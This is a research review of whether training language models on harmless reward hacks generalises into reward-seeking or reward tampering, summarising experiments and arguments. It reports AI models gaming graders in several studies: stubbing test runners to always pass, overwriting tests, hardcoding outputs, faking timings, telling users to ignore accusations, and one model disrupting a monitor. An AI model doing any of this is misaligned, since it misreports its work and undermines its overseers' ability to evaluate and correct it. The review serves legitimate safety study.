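# Does training on harmless reward hacks make language models more willing to give themselves reward?

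## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, in stages. A model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Further training, much of which uses scores, then shapes how it answers requests. A *grader* (test code, another model or a person) gives each answer a number, called the *reward*, and the training process uses the reward to make similar answers more or less likely.

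Graders are imperfect, so some answers score well even though nobody wanted them. Suppose a developer asks a model for a short poem about winter and grades it with a program that counts winter words. An honest poem might contain four or five. Four lines of "snow frost ice snow frost ice" contain twenty-four, so the program scores them far higher. Padding the poem like this is a *reward hack*, an action that scores highly with the grader but is not what the task's designer wanted. This one is *harmless* because a bad poem hurts nobody.

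The question is whether training on harmless reward hacks makes a model more willing to give itself reward, that is, to take a score it has not earned, in settings its training did not cover. "Willing" need only refer to the share of opportunities to take an unearned score that the model uses, and need not imply anything about its inner life.

Researchers use "reward hack" in different ways. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, count an action as a hack if a model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. They note that some authors use the term only for exploits during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation function, including after training. The wider sense suits this question better because the question is about what a model does after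 training.

### Two ways to train on a hack

A model can learn to pad poems by imitation. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a developer collects example answers and trains the model to make similar text more likely. If the examples are padded poems, the model learns to pad. This doesn't require a grader, because someone has already put the hack in the data.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model writes many poems, the grader scores them, and training reinforces the ones with high reward. If one poem happens to repeat "snow" a few times, it scores well, and the next batch uses the word more often. Isaac Dunn's post *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* (2025) points out that human evaluation of every training episode is impractical, so RL needs an automated reward, which is often an imperfect substitute for an expert's judgement. A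 reward hack gets high reward by definition, so RL reinforces it whenever the model produces one.

The two methods overlap. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, used expert iteration, in which a model attempts a set of tasks and the researchers fine-tune it on only the attempts above a reward threshold. The model learns by imitation, but reward determines which attempts it imitates. Hacks can also enter supervised data by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, a study of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), hacking emerged when even a small fraction of hacking examples leaked into the fine-tuning data.

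A model fine-tuned on padded poems copies exploits that someone else produced, whereas RL reinforces exploits that the model produced itself, often along with the reasoning that led to them. There is no strong reason to assume that both kinds of training have the same effect, so a result from one is weaker evidence about the other.

### Four kinds of self-assigned reward

*Self-assigned reward* is a score that a model sets or fixes for itself instead of earning it by doing the task. The term covers quite different acts, and a framework that predates today's chatbots helps to sort them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the parts of a reward process that designers tend to treat as one. Cut down to a single step, their model says

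$$r = R\big(O(s;\,\Theta^{O});\,\Theta^{R}\big)$$

Here $s$ is what actually happened, including the model's answer. $O$ turns that into the evidence the grader sees, and $\Theta^{O}$ is whatever controls that step, such as where the camera points or who fills in the log. $R$ is the scoring rule, with its own settings $\Theta^{R}$, and $r$ is the resulting reward. The designer hopes that $r$ is high only when $s$ is good. A model can break that link in four places, listed from the least direct to the most.

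**Picking an answer known to be wrong but highly scored.** The model chooses a bad $s$ without interfering with the scoring. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a test of this from multiple-choice questions. The prompt names one incorrect answer and states that the grader will give it the most points, and picking that answer counts as a hack. Everitt and colleagues would call this reward gaming rather than reward tampering. The reward is self-assigned only in a loose sense, because the model doesn't set its own score. This case is on the list because the model has enough information to see that the points are unearned.

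**Altering the evidence the grader reads.** Here the model acts on $\Theta^{O}$. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. For language models, the evidence is usually a document. One of McKee-Reid and colleagues' tasks rewards a model for editing a checklist so that research it never did looks finished. In one of Dunn's scenarios, an agent piloting a drone has a command that deletes entries from the flight log used to decide whether it receives a penalty.

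**Changing the scoring rule.** The target here is $\Theta^{R}$. In the winter poem, a model with access to the grading program could add "the" to the list of winter words. The environment in *Countdown-Code* lets a model either solve a mathematical problem or alter the test code that checks the solution. The researchers can verify the mathematics separately, so they can tell a real pass from one produced by altering the test.

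A model **writes in its own score** when it bypasses the evidence and the rule and sets $r$ directly. Everitt and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which rats pressed a button to stimulate an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre until they forgot to eat and sleep. Similarly, a language model with access to the file of marks could enter full marks for its own poem.

Everitt and colleagues put the last two together, since both interfere with the implemented reward function. For language models it is worth keeping them apart. Rewriting test code takes some skill, so a model that never does it may simply be unable to. Filling in a number takes none, and a low rate there is better evidence that the model leaves unearned reward alone. (*Reward tampering*, the usual name for interference with the scoring process itself, covers everything on the list except picking the wrong answer.)

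How directly a model gets reward is separate from how much harm it does. A model that awards itself full marks for a poem is assigning its own reward as directly as possible, but it does almost no damage. In Dunn's drone scenario, the agent's reward depends on the number of hot fires it detects, so it can raise its reward indirectly but dangerously by lighting a new fire with an onboard torch.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

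When somebody reports that training on hacks made a model "more willing to reward itself", the finding could be any of these:

- Training raises the rate of familiar hacks. The model does more of what it practised.
- Training raises willingness to take unearned reward in new settings, including settings where the exploit looks nothing like the ones in the training data.
- Training creates *reward-seeking*. The model acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards, across settings and not only where a known exploit works.

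The winter poem shows how the claim about familiar hacks can be true on its own. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model one habit, which is to repeat words whenever a request for a poem mentions counting them. If the model is then given a bookkeeping task in which it records its own mark at the end, nothing triggers the habit, so it does the books and enters an honest mark. If it is asked for another poem, and the request mentions the word count but adds that this time a human judge will reward originality and mark down repetition, it still pads the poem and loses points. A reward-seeking model would have stopped padding. This model therefore hacks far more than it did before fine-tuning, but it is no more willing to take unearned reward elsewhere and does not track reward at all.

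Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint post from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They write that a model can reward-hack without seeking reward, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped and never reasoning about the reward process. A reward-seeker can also behave well, as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. They still expect the two to occur together in practice when a model's hacks are sophisticated and general, so heavy reward hackers are a sensible place to look for reward-seeking.

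The companion paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines reward-seeking more carefully, as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about it. Getting high reward is not enough. The paper excludes a well-known agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which learned to loop and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race, because the agent had no awareness of its situation. Reward-seeking can also depend on context. The same model might follow rough rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason openly about graders in a coding task that resembles its RL training.

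Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards exactly what the developer intended, because a reward-seeker and an honest model then give the same answers. Højmark and colleagues therefore change what a model believes about the grader and measure the *grader gap*, which is how much more often the model shows a feature when it believes the grader, rather than an opposing authority, wants it.

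A model's hacking can also transfer well beyond its training tasks without reward-seeking, the general pursuit of reward. The model might learn a dozen tricks, use them wherever they seem roughly to fit, and occasionally improvise a new one.

### Where the question came from

The older worry was theoretical. Everitt and colleagues asked when an RL agent would have an *instrumental goal* to tamper with its reward process, meaning that it would tamper in order to get more reward. Their causal diagrams can rule such a goal out but can't prove that it exists, so they concluded only that a standard RL agent may have one. They also thought that the agents of the time were mostly incapable of serious tampering.

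Researchers could test this once language models could write and run code. According to McKee-Reid and colleagues, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) found that models fine-tuned on a series of gameable tasks can go from basic sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to more egregious deception such as reward tampering. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on toy conversations in which the assistant hacks its reward. According to Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models then hacked unseen tasks, including more realistic ones, and did so in more egregious ways. Both summaries rely on these later descriptions, not the original papers.

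One of the two studies suggests that small exploits can lead to tampering, and the other that the exploits can be close to trivial. Reinforcing a hack makes that particular sequence of actions more likely. In the post, Dunn raises the underlying question of whether it also makes a model hack in other contexts, where the hack would take different actions. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) extended the question from hacking to a model's behavior in general.

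### What a sound test needs

Measuring the effect of training on reward hacks requires knowing how often the model hacked before that training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every frontier model they tested gamed its task in most of their eight settings, with no extra training from them. A hacking rate measured only after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuning caused the hacking. A before-and-after comparison can also mislead, because part of any rise may come from greater skill. When the same researchers compared open-weight models before and after RL, they found that the earlier versions had more trouble making progress in some of the complicated tasks, to the point where hacking was impossible for them.

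A test also needs a comparison model fine-tuned on the same requests for the same amount of training, with honest answers in place of hacks. Fine-tuning on nearly anything can change a model's style, its answer length and how readily it refuses, and some of those changes could affect a hacking score. Only a comparison with the honestly trained model isolates the effect of the hacks. The dataset from Taylor and colleagues suits this design because each item has both a hacking answer and an honest one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) has since reused it to reduce hacking in a model that already hacks.

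The next term is *non-hackable tasks*, which are matched to the *hackable* ones but arranged so that honest work scores best. Dunn includes them because a model that behaves badly everywhere and a model that cheats only when cheating raises its score look identical on hackable tasks. Non-hackable tasks are hard to write well. Dunn's pipeline had a language model make each one by minimally editing a hackable scenario, and human checkers judged that 88% of the hackable scenarios reliably worked as intended but only 64% of the non-hackable ones. The wording of a task also matters, because a model told that a wrong answer will earn the most points may give that answer simply to follow what looks like an instruction. To avoid this, Dunn's scenarios make clear that the hack is unethical and forbidden.

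Finally, one training run is not enough. McKee-Reid and colleagues ran their whole training sequence three times. With a version of the method that let the model reflect on its low scores and try again, two of the runs produced models that occasionally edited their own reward function, and the third did not. A single run could have given either result. The choice of model also matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes supervised fine-tuning experiments in which a tendency to hack spread across coding problems much more readily in OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models.

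## The view that rewarded exploits teach a model to seek reward in general

In principle, a model could learn to seek reward in general from being rewarded for something as trivial as padding a poem. The argument for this depends more on the reasoning that leads the model to pad the poem than on the padding itself.

### Why unrelated exploits might reinforce one habit of thought

A model might encounter three flawed graders during RL: a program that counts winter words, a person who gives higher marks to answers that agree with him, and a checker that runs the same three tests on every piece of code. The model could get high reward by repeating "snow" for the first, endorsing the person's false claim for the second, and writing a program that merely stores the three expected outputs for the third. These actions have nothing in common, so if the model learned only them, it would be no better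 at exploiting a fourth flawed grader.

But a model that reasons in writing before it answers may reach all three the same way, by working out what the grader will look at and then supplying it. RL reinforces the whole output that led to a high score, including the reasoning. Reasoning about the grader earns credit on every task with a flaw, while repeating "snow" earns credit only on poems, so over enough tasks RL should reinforce that reasoning more than any single trick.

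A habit of working out what the grader will look at can also help a model where no known exploit works. In the bookkeeping task, a padding habit didn't help, but a model that routinely works out what the grader will look at would find that the grader reads a number the model itself enters.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, states the general principle that we should expect AI systems to have the patterns of thought that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. Its post *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is a natural guess about what training selects, because it is a simple goal and requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. The post also argues that these assumptions make several related goals plausible, so the principle doesn't single out reward.

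The mathematics shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that on one task the model reasons about the grader with probability $p$. It earns an average reward of $s$ when it does, and $l$ when it relies on what it has learned about that particular task. Its expected reward is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

Let an adjustable number $z$ set $p$ through the logistic curve $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training that increases $J$ then moves $z$ at a rate proportional to

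$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(s-l)$$

If $s$ is larger than $l$, reasoning about the grader spreads, but slowly while it is rare. With $p = 0.01$ and a gap of 0.5, the rate is about 0.005. If there are 100 such tasks and the reasoning carries over fully between them, the 100 pushes all act on the same $z$ and add up to about 0.5, while skill at a particular task, such as writing a good winter poem, gets a push from that task alone. In simulations of a similar toy model, reward-seeking won out once the number of different tasks passed a threshold, and the threshold was higher when the reasoning started out rarer.

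However, the simulations assume the disputed claims that reasoning about the grader earns more reward at the start and transfers well, while ordinary skill hardly transfers at all. If honest work scores as well as gaming, the gap $s-l$ is zero and nothing increases reasoning about the grader. In the extreme case, a model could earn high reward by memorising a good action for every training task.

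The starting value of $p$ is not zero. McKee-Reid and colleagues found that GPT-4o, o1-preview and two smaller OpenAI models could game their tasks by reflecting on earlier attempts within one context, without training on gameable tasks. Training on hacks would then amplify an existing behavior, which is easier than creating a new one.

### How one hack can lead to the next

RL can't reinforce an exploit the model never tries. A model can find simple hacks by accident, but it might find an exploit that takes five deliberate steps only once in a million attempts. If earlier hacks have taught the model to inspect the grading process on one attempt in a hundred, and inspection reveals the exploit one time in ten, the model finds it about once in a thousand attempts. Training then reinforces both the exploit and the inspecting, so the model should find the next exploit sooner. This is the feedback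 argument for why harmless hacks could matter.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it "almost tautologically true" that successful cheating in training strengthens the tendency to cheat. This is right for the particular hack that scored well, but the question here is whether rewarding that hack also strengthens a general tendency to cheat, and that isn't true by definition.

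The review's examples give some support to this view. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions that its coding agents had been using to cheat, the agents tried other commands, so they weren't just repeating a fixed trick. But RL on honest tasks also teaches persistence, and a good programmer also tries another command when one fails. Rogero also reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months. OpenAI removed their access, patched the flaws and continued training, and within days the models found a new way to use the same system. He interprets this as training reinforcing the search for exploits. This fits the feedback argument well, but it is hard to tell how much the earlier success contributed without a comparison model that had never succeeded at hacking.

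*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence by comparing two sibling DeepSeek models on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had further RL, hacked substantially more often than V3. This links RL to hacking, but it doesn't separate the effect of rewarded hacks from RL's other effects.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* raises the same problem. It argues that flawed rewards would directly encourage a model to think about the limits of its evaluation. But it also lists other lessons of RL that could produce hacking, such as persistence and a readiness to try unlikely solutions, and it leaves open whether RL with perfect reward signals would have the same effect. If it would, harmless hacks in training aren't the main cause. One example comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which asked OpenAI's o3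 to speed up code for a graphics processor. The model first copied the reference solution's output, and later tampered with the time measurements so that it could record any duration. That is close to writing in its own score, though nobody outside OpenAI knows which hacks o3's training had rewarded.

The model also has to start using exploits before training can reward them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, ran RL on coding tasks with a deliberately weak checker beside a secure one and tracked the difference between the two rewards. The difference grew about five times more slowly than reward itself, and no run the group could afford produced high rates of hacking. Some of the difference wasn't hacking, because the weak checker also passed honest programs with bugs. So hacking can be hard to produce with modest models and budgets. Large developers train for far longer, so this is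 weak evidence about them.

### The 2024 experiment: eight sets of tasks

In 2024 Kei Nishimura-Gasparian and an earlier group of colleagues tested the shared-reasoning argument in what they described as the first study of whether reward hacking generalises. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four datasets, each with a different kind of mild hack, and tested it on four others with kinds it had not seen. All eight datasets consist of short, multiple-choice text tasks.

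| Set | Role | Situation | What scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: opinion | Training | A person reveals an opinion on politics or language technology and asks whether the model shares it | Agreeing |
| Sycophancy: fact | Training | A person states a false belief, then asks a factual question about it | The false belief |
| Theory-of-mind mirroring | Training | A person asks about an event that the model knows of and the person missed | What the person wrongly believes |
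| Revealing score | Training | An exam question with the grader's points shown beside each answer | The answer with the most points, though it is wrong |
| World-affecting: approval | Test | A choice between an ethical action and an unethical one that would please a human | The unethical action |
| World-affecting: reward | Test | The same choice, but the unethical action would earn the model a reward | The unethical action |
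| Code selection | Test | A choice between a sound program that fails one faulty test and a useless one that stores the expected outputs | The useless program |
| Email assistant | Test | The model sorts three emails for its user, and the last accuses the model of serious misconduct | Telling the user to ignore the accusation |

The researchers wanted the training sets to resemble flaws that real models already had and the test sets to be more serious. In one approval item, a model designing an advertisement chooses between photographs of real customers and flattering edited images. In one reward item, an architect's assistant that earns a reward for every original design can submit lightly altered plans from someone else's contest entry.

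None of the test items lets the model change the scoring rule or enter a score, so the study can't show the most direct kind of reward tampering. World-affecting: reward comes closest to knowingly accepting unearned reward, because the prompt mentions the reward and the model takes it for work it hasn't done. Email assistant comes closest to tampering, since the model can keep evidence of its own misconduct from the person who would act on it. In the milder Code selection, the model picks a bad program that the tests happen to favour. The multiple-choice test in the 2026 suite by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also shows the model the points, and *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods of detecting reward hacking, reuses the 2024 questions.

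### Fifteen rounds of expert iteration

The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 2,000 examples to make it reason in a scratchpad that the grader ignores and behave more like a model trained only to be helpful. They then ran 15 rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the model answered 100 hackable prompts from each of the four training sets, five times each, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Over all 15 rounds, the model trained on 6,000 of the 30,000 answers it wrote.

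This setup suits the shared-reasoning argument. The grader never read the scratchpad, but selecting high-scoring answers also selected the reasoning that tended to precede them. The model wrote that reasoning itself, so any change in it came from the selection by reward.

After training, the model hacked 2.6 times as often on average across the four test sets. The rate rose by 19 percentage points on code selection, 1 point on email assistant, and somewhere in between on the other two. If 2.6 is the ratio of the two average rates, the average was between 3% and 9% before training and between 9% and 24% after, so the trained model still gave the honest answer most of the time.

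The pattern across the sets matters more than the average. Scores barely changed on the set that most resembles tampering, and they rose most on code selection, where the prompt states that the tests alone will decide the evaluation. A model could pick the useless program there because it takes that statement as what the user wants. Some of the trained model's published reasoning fits this explanation. On a hospital scheduling item, it chose to rush a complex operation, reasoning that the stated goal was to minimise waiting times. On code selection, it noted that the task called for choosing only by the tests. When it told a user to ignore a complaint about its own replies, it reasoned in its scratchpad that the complaint wasn't the most critical email, and didn't mention avoiding consequences. These are only a few illustrative samples, but they look more like literal-mindedness or poor judgement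 than pursuit of reward.

To check this more systematically, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label samples of the model's reasoning from before and after training. The labels recorded whether the model considered the beliefs of the person or grader it was answering and chose its response accordingly, and whether it thought about how its response would be evaluated. Both became more common. This is the study's best evidence for the argument, which predicts this change. The researchers proposed that training on several hackable datasets most strongly reinforces the reasoning that earns reward on all of them, and that this reasoning then carries over to other tasks.

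However, the researchers measured the first feature only on the four training sets, where the model had somebody to please. They measured the second on all eight sets, so it could show the reasoning spreading to new tasks, but the combined figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from the test sets. They also didn't test whether removing the reasoning would stop the hacking.

### Imitation, honest data and non-hackable tasks

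The same group also tried supervised fine-tuning and *few-shot learning*, which puts 20 worked examples into the prompt without changing the model. GPT-4 wrote the examples after being told to want human approval above everything else, and the researchers kept only those that scored highly. For fine-tuning, they used 75 hackable and 75 non-hackable examples from each applicable training set. To measure transfer to one of the training sets, they left it out and trained on the other three.

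Both methods raised hacking on held-out sets by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0 over the stronger of two baselines, with and without a scratchpad. The baselines were the original model and one given examples from a GPT-4 instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. The second baseline was needed because honest examples also raised hacking in most settings. The researchers suggested that fine-tuning on almost any data can weaken a model's safeguards, or that practice taught the model to handle this type of question. The 2.6-fold rise from expert iteration compares one model before and after training, so it may include some of the same effect.

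Two fine-tuning results count against the simple version of the shared-reasoning explanation. Models trained on answers alone still hacked on 25% of held-out tasks, compared with 35% for models also trained on written reasoning. Written reasoning helped but wasn't necessary for transfer, though a model may do some such reasoning without writing it down. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 of its own sycophantic answers about opinions. Hacking rose on every set except code selection and email assistant, the two that looked least like sycophancy. In some cases, this training transferred better than training on examples with explicit reasoning about hacks.

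Five of the eight sets had non-hackable variants, which bear most directly on whether the models learned to seek reward. A reward-seeking model should do well on these, since it only has to work out what earns reward. On average, models fine-tuned on hacking data earned *less* reward there than models fine-tuned on honest data, although the size and even the direction of the difference varied between settings. The sycophancy-trained model did worse than both of its baselines. This looks more like a tendency to give pleasing or disreputable answers than attention to reward, since a model attending to reward would have stopped giving such answers where they didn't earn it. The grader gap, which Højmark and colleagues devised two years later, tests for that attention more directly.

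### What has changed since GPT-3.5

The researchers acknowledged that between 50% and 100% of their training prompts were hackable, far more than in normal training. They also noted that the hacks were so easy that a model might sometimes choose one without trying to, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't carry out some of the more sophisticated ones even when told to. They tried to repeat the work on GPT-4, but rate limits and OpenAI's moderation filters stopped everything except a few-shot test, which gave similar results. A 2023 model picking letters from a list is very different from an agent that can read and edit its own grader, so we can infer little from the first about how often the second would do so.

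Later work has used stronger models and harder tasks. The low-harm fine-tuning study, for example, used GPT-4.1. Two results from 2026 are relevant to whether different hacks have something in common. In *Countdown-Code*, models learned to hack by overriding the code that checks a mathematical answer. The researchers then tested them on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where the hack was instead to write the answers to the visible tests straight into the program. Hacking rose after fine-tuning and again after RL in all three small Qwen models they tested. Depending on the model and the stage of training, 5–40% of the solutions that passed the visible tests showed exploit-like behaviour. *Countdown-Code* concludes that the models had learned a disposition to exploit imperfect rewards rather than any specific technique.

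The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. Overriding a checker and hardcoding the expected outputs are different techniques, but both get past a test of code. A model could have learned that passing tests is what matters in programming without learning anything about graders in other settings.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports transfer between less similar behaviours. Training a model to game code raised its sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in its training rewarded sycophancy. Training a model on sycophancy raised its code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training on both hacks and a third, padding answers to exploit a grader's preference for length, had a larger effect than training on any one alone. Flattering a user and gaming a test have no actions in common, so memorised tricks explain this transfer poorly.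 It would make sense if the model had learned to consider what the grader will look at, but also if it had become less honest in general, without thinking about graders.

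## The view that models learn a set of exploits and no general drive

One version of this view is that training gives a model many exploits and some readiness to use them, but no general pursuit of reward. This is more plausible than the version in which the model only memorises tricks, because memorised tricks can't explain why training on flattery would increase code gaming.

### What a high score strengthens

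In the simplest form of RL, one attempt changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, r\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is everything the model wrote in response, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to $y$. The gradient is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The step size $\alpha$ is a small constant, and $r$ is the reward. Practical methods usually adjust $r$ first, for example by subtracting the average reward, so that below-average answers become less likely.

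The training program uses the reward only as a multiplier that sets how far to move the parameters, and the model never receives it as input. What the update strengthens depends on how the model arrived at $y$. Suppose a model pads a winter poem because it has learned the rule "if the request mentions counting words, repeat them". A high score strengthens that rule, but it strengthens reasoning about the grader only if the model reasoned about the grader while producing the poem.

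Højmark and colleagues credit Turner (2022) with the point that a model can consistently earn high reward without reasoning about the reward process or even representing the concept of reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, was arguing against the assumption that an RL agent must want reward because RL theory describes it as maximising reward.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with it, so training need not favour a model that wants reward. On the winter poem, a model that wants reward and a model that just repeats "snow" get the same score, so training on that score can't favour either one. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people have that as their main aim.

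This view gets weaker as the graders become more varied, because an exploit like repeating "snow" earns reward on only one task. But a model can also learn a habit that is broader than one trick and narrower than reward-seeking. Making the tests pass by any means, for example, earns reward on nearly every coding task, and a model can do it without knowing that the tests feed into a training process. If such a habit earns almost as much reward as reasoning about the grader, training puts little pressure on the model to learn that reasoning.

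The argument is strongest for an agent that knows nothing when RL begins, since it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. A language model has already been trained on text about reward functions and AI systems that exploit them. Turner now accepts that RL could reinforce thoughts about reward that come from this text, and he thinks models that optimise reward are more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary RL won't produce such a model unless developers aim for it.

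### Why hacking and talk of reward don't settle the matter

Turner reserves the term "reward optimiser" for an agent that reliably prefers reward without a completed task to a completed task without reward. In the winter poem example, such an agent would rather enter full marks with no poem than write a good poem that the program fails to score. Few hacks present a model with that choice. A model that writes the expected test outputs into its program passes in an unintended way but doesn't tamper with the scoring. Turner therefore thinks that the reward hacking researchers have mostly observed doesn't show that reward is the model's goal. Some cases, such as o3's tampering with the time measurements in METR's test, are harder to classify.

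A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. If a model writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this", it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase it picked up from texts about AI. It might want reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its goals. Or it might want reward for its own sake. Turner's argument denies only this last possibility. This ambiguity limits what we can infer from the 2024 experiment, where the model thought about its evaluation more often after training. A model can also act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down, as Højmark and colleagues point out.

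Turner's standard is stricter than this question requires, because the definition of reward-seeking from Højmark and colleagues also covers a model that seeks reward only as a means to something else. A model could meet that definition and still turn down full marks for a missing poem. Models that meet Turner's standard and models that meet only the broader definition would act alike in most uses, but they would act differently when they can enter their own scores. Evidence from ordinary coding hacks is therefore a poor guide to that case.

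### An experiment with many kinds of hack

Yudelson and Ivanov provide the most direct evidence for the view. They used RL to train two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks with flawed graders to find out what else a model learns when it learns to hack.

Yudelson and Ivanov took some of their tasks from existing collections and built others themselves. The existing tasks were either already hackable or edited to make the hacks more interesting. Earlier studies generally had one to three exploits that worked on every problem, so a model could memorise one and ignore the task. Yudelson and Ivanov wanted a model to have to work out its hack from the situation. In one family of tasks, they varied how the tests worked so that no single exploit would succeed on every task.

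Both models still found a universal exploit, which was to replace the system program that runs the tests with a dummy that always reports success. It didn't become their main exploit, but the researchers suspect it might have with longer training. This exploit illustrates the pressure towards a fixed trick, since a model that has one no longer needs to think about how a particular grader works.

The models' other hacks included overwriting test files, reading the expected answers and returning them, and doing slow calculations before a timer started. One task asked for a program that compresses data. Some solutions saved the data uncompressed in a separate file and returned a short string in its place, then read the file back when asked to decompress.

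The researchers also did not use *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented articles and papers so that it acts as if their claims were true. Some earlier studies had used such documents to tell models about the available hacks before RL. Here the models found the hacks on their own, the first ones fairly easily. The researchers helped by arranging the tasks in a curriculum and changing the mix as the models mastered some of them.

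The training went better with GPT-OSS than with Kimi. Kimi hacked less to begin with, and the researchers had more trouble finding good training settings for it. It never discovered a hack on one collection of software repair tasks. Late in the run, however, GPT-OSS began to output random tokens in a small fraction of attempts. The researchers discarded that part of the run, but they note that the cause may have affected earlier versions of the model more subtly.

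The two models also reasoned differently. On most attempts where GPT-OSS hacked, it first thought about how to solve the problem, then wrote something like "but we can cheat", and then worked out at length how to do it. Sometimes it tried an honest solution first and failed. Kimi never announced that it was going to cheat, even when its hack took several deliberate steps. GPT-OSS's remarks show that it could recognise a hack as cheating, but not why it was trying to make the tests pass.

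### What carried over to new tasks

Yudelson and Ivanov tested the trained models on tasks kept out of training. The models attempted hacks much more often than the untrained versions and succeeded more often, though the gains were uneven. The tests included the *School of Reward Hacks* tasks, *ImpossibleBench*, which measures how readily models exploit test cases, and a chess test from Palisade Research. Aghyad Deeb designed several of the tests to detect reward-seeking.

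| Test | Opportunity | Result after training |
|---|---|---|
| *School of Reward Hacks* | Simple tasks with gameable scoring, many unrelated to computing | More hacking, including on tasks outside software |
| *ImpossibleBench* | Coding tasks whose tests a model can exploit | More hacking |
| Chess | A game against the engine Stockfish in which a model can cheat | More cheating |
| Extra processors | Getting more processors than allowed to speed up a calculation | Steadily more hacking as training went on, mostly by an unexpected route: doing long calculations in advance |
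| `log_hacks` | An exploit similar to some in training | Far from the certain success that the researchers expected |
| Maze | A file containing the reward function, which the model could find by looking around | Seldom looked, but exploited the file when it found it |
| Number guessing | A highly rewarded action that a model has to discover | Rarely explored far enough, but took the action when it did |

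The largest gains were on tests that resembled the training tasks or made the scoring fairly obvious. When the researchers read transcripts of the failures, they often found that the model had tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped. In other transcripts, the model had misunderstood what would earn reward.

From this they infer that the models learned a set of transferable strategies and a "light drive" to use them in place of honest attempts. They reason that a general drive to seek reward should produce fairly even gains wherever a score can be gamed, but the models did well in situations close to training and badly in others. The maze is their clearest example, because any model that searched could find the information needed to game it.

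The toolkit view is a claim about how persistent and how general the hacking is, and it is compatible with models doing new things. The researchers hadn't anticipated the solution to the processor test, and the improvement on the non-software part of *School of Reward Hacks* shows that the models had learned more than a habit of tampering with tests.

EleutherAI found a similar pattern using imitation, which is weaker evidence about RL. Fine-tuning on examples of exploits mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when a prompt told them to look. However, one Qwen model and one GPT-OSS model showed some ability to replace real functionality with a mock-up only after fine-tuning. When the prompt didn't ask for exploits, the GPT-OSS models still used them in about 25% of cases, while the rate for the Qwen models fell below 5%.

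### The search for broader bad behaviour

If the training had changed the models' character, it might have shown up as *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov looked for this in several ways.

They asked the questions that Betley and colleagues (2025) had used to reveal misalignment in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. A language model judged the answers, and the share it rated misaligned stayed at around 1%. The researchers also audited GPT-OSS with Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic, and found no significant differences between the trained and untrained versions. Results on the *Machiavelli* benchmark were too noisy to show anything. They also ran six tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, which cover behaviours such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Both models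 scored near zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitoring system, as it had before training.

Both models became misaligned when the researchers repeated the insecure-code experiment on them with supervised fine-tuning, so their low scores don't mean they are immune. The earlier RL studies also had differing results. MacDiarmid and colleagues found strong misalignment, while the UK AI Security Institute's replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found it only unevenly.

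Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment. *Inoculation prompting* means telling a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable there, so that it doesn't spread. They did the reverse, inserting a prompt that forbade reward hacking in extreme terms while the graders kept rewarding it. One version called hacking one of the clearest signs of a misaligned model. A model that keeps hacking under this prompt is practising disobedience, and the worry was that it might become more generally disobedient or malicious.

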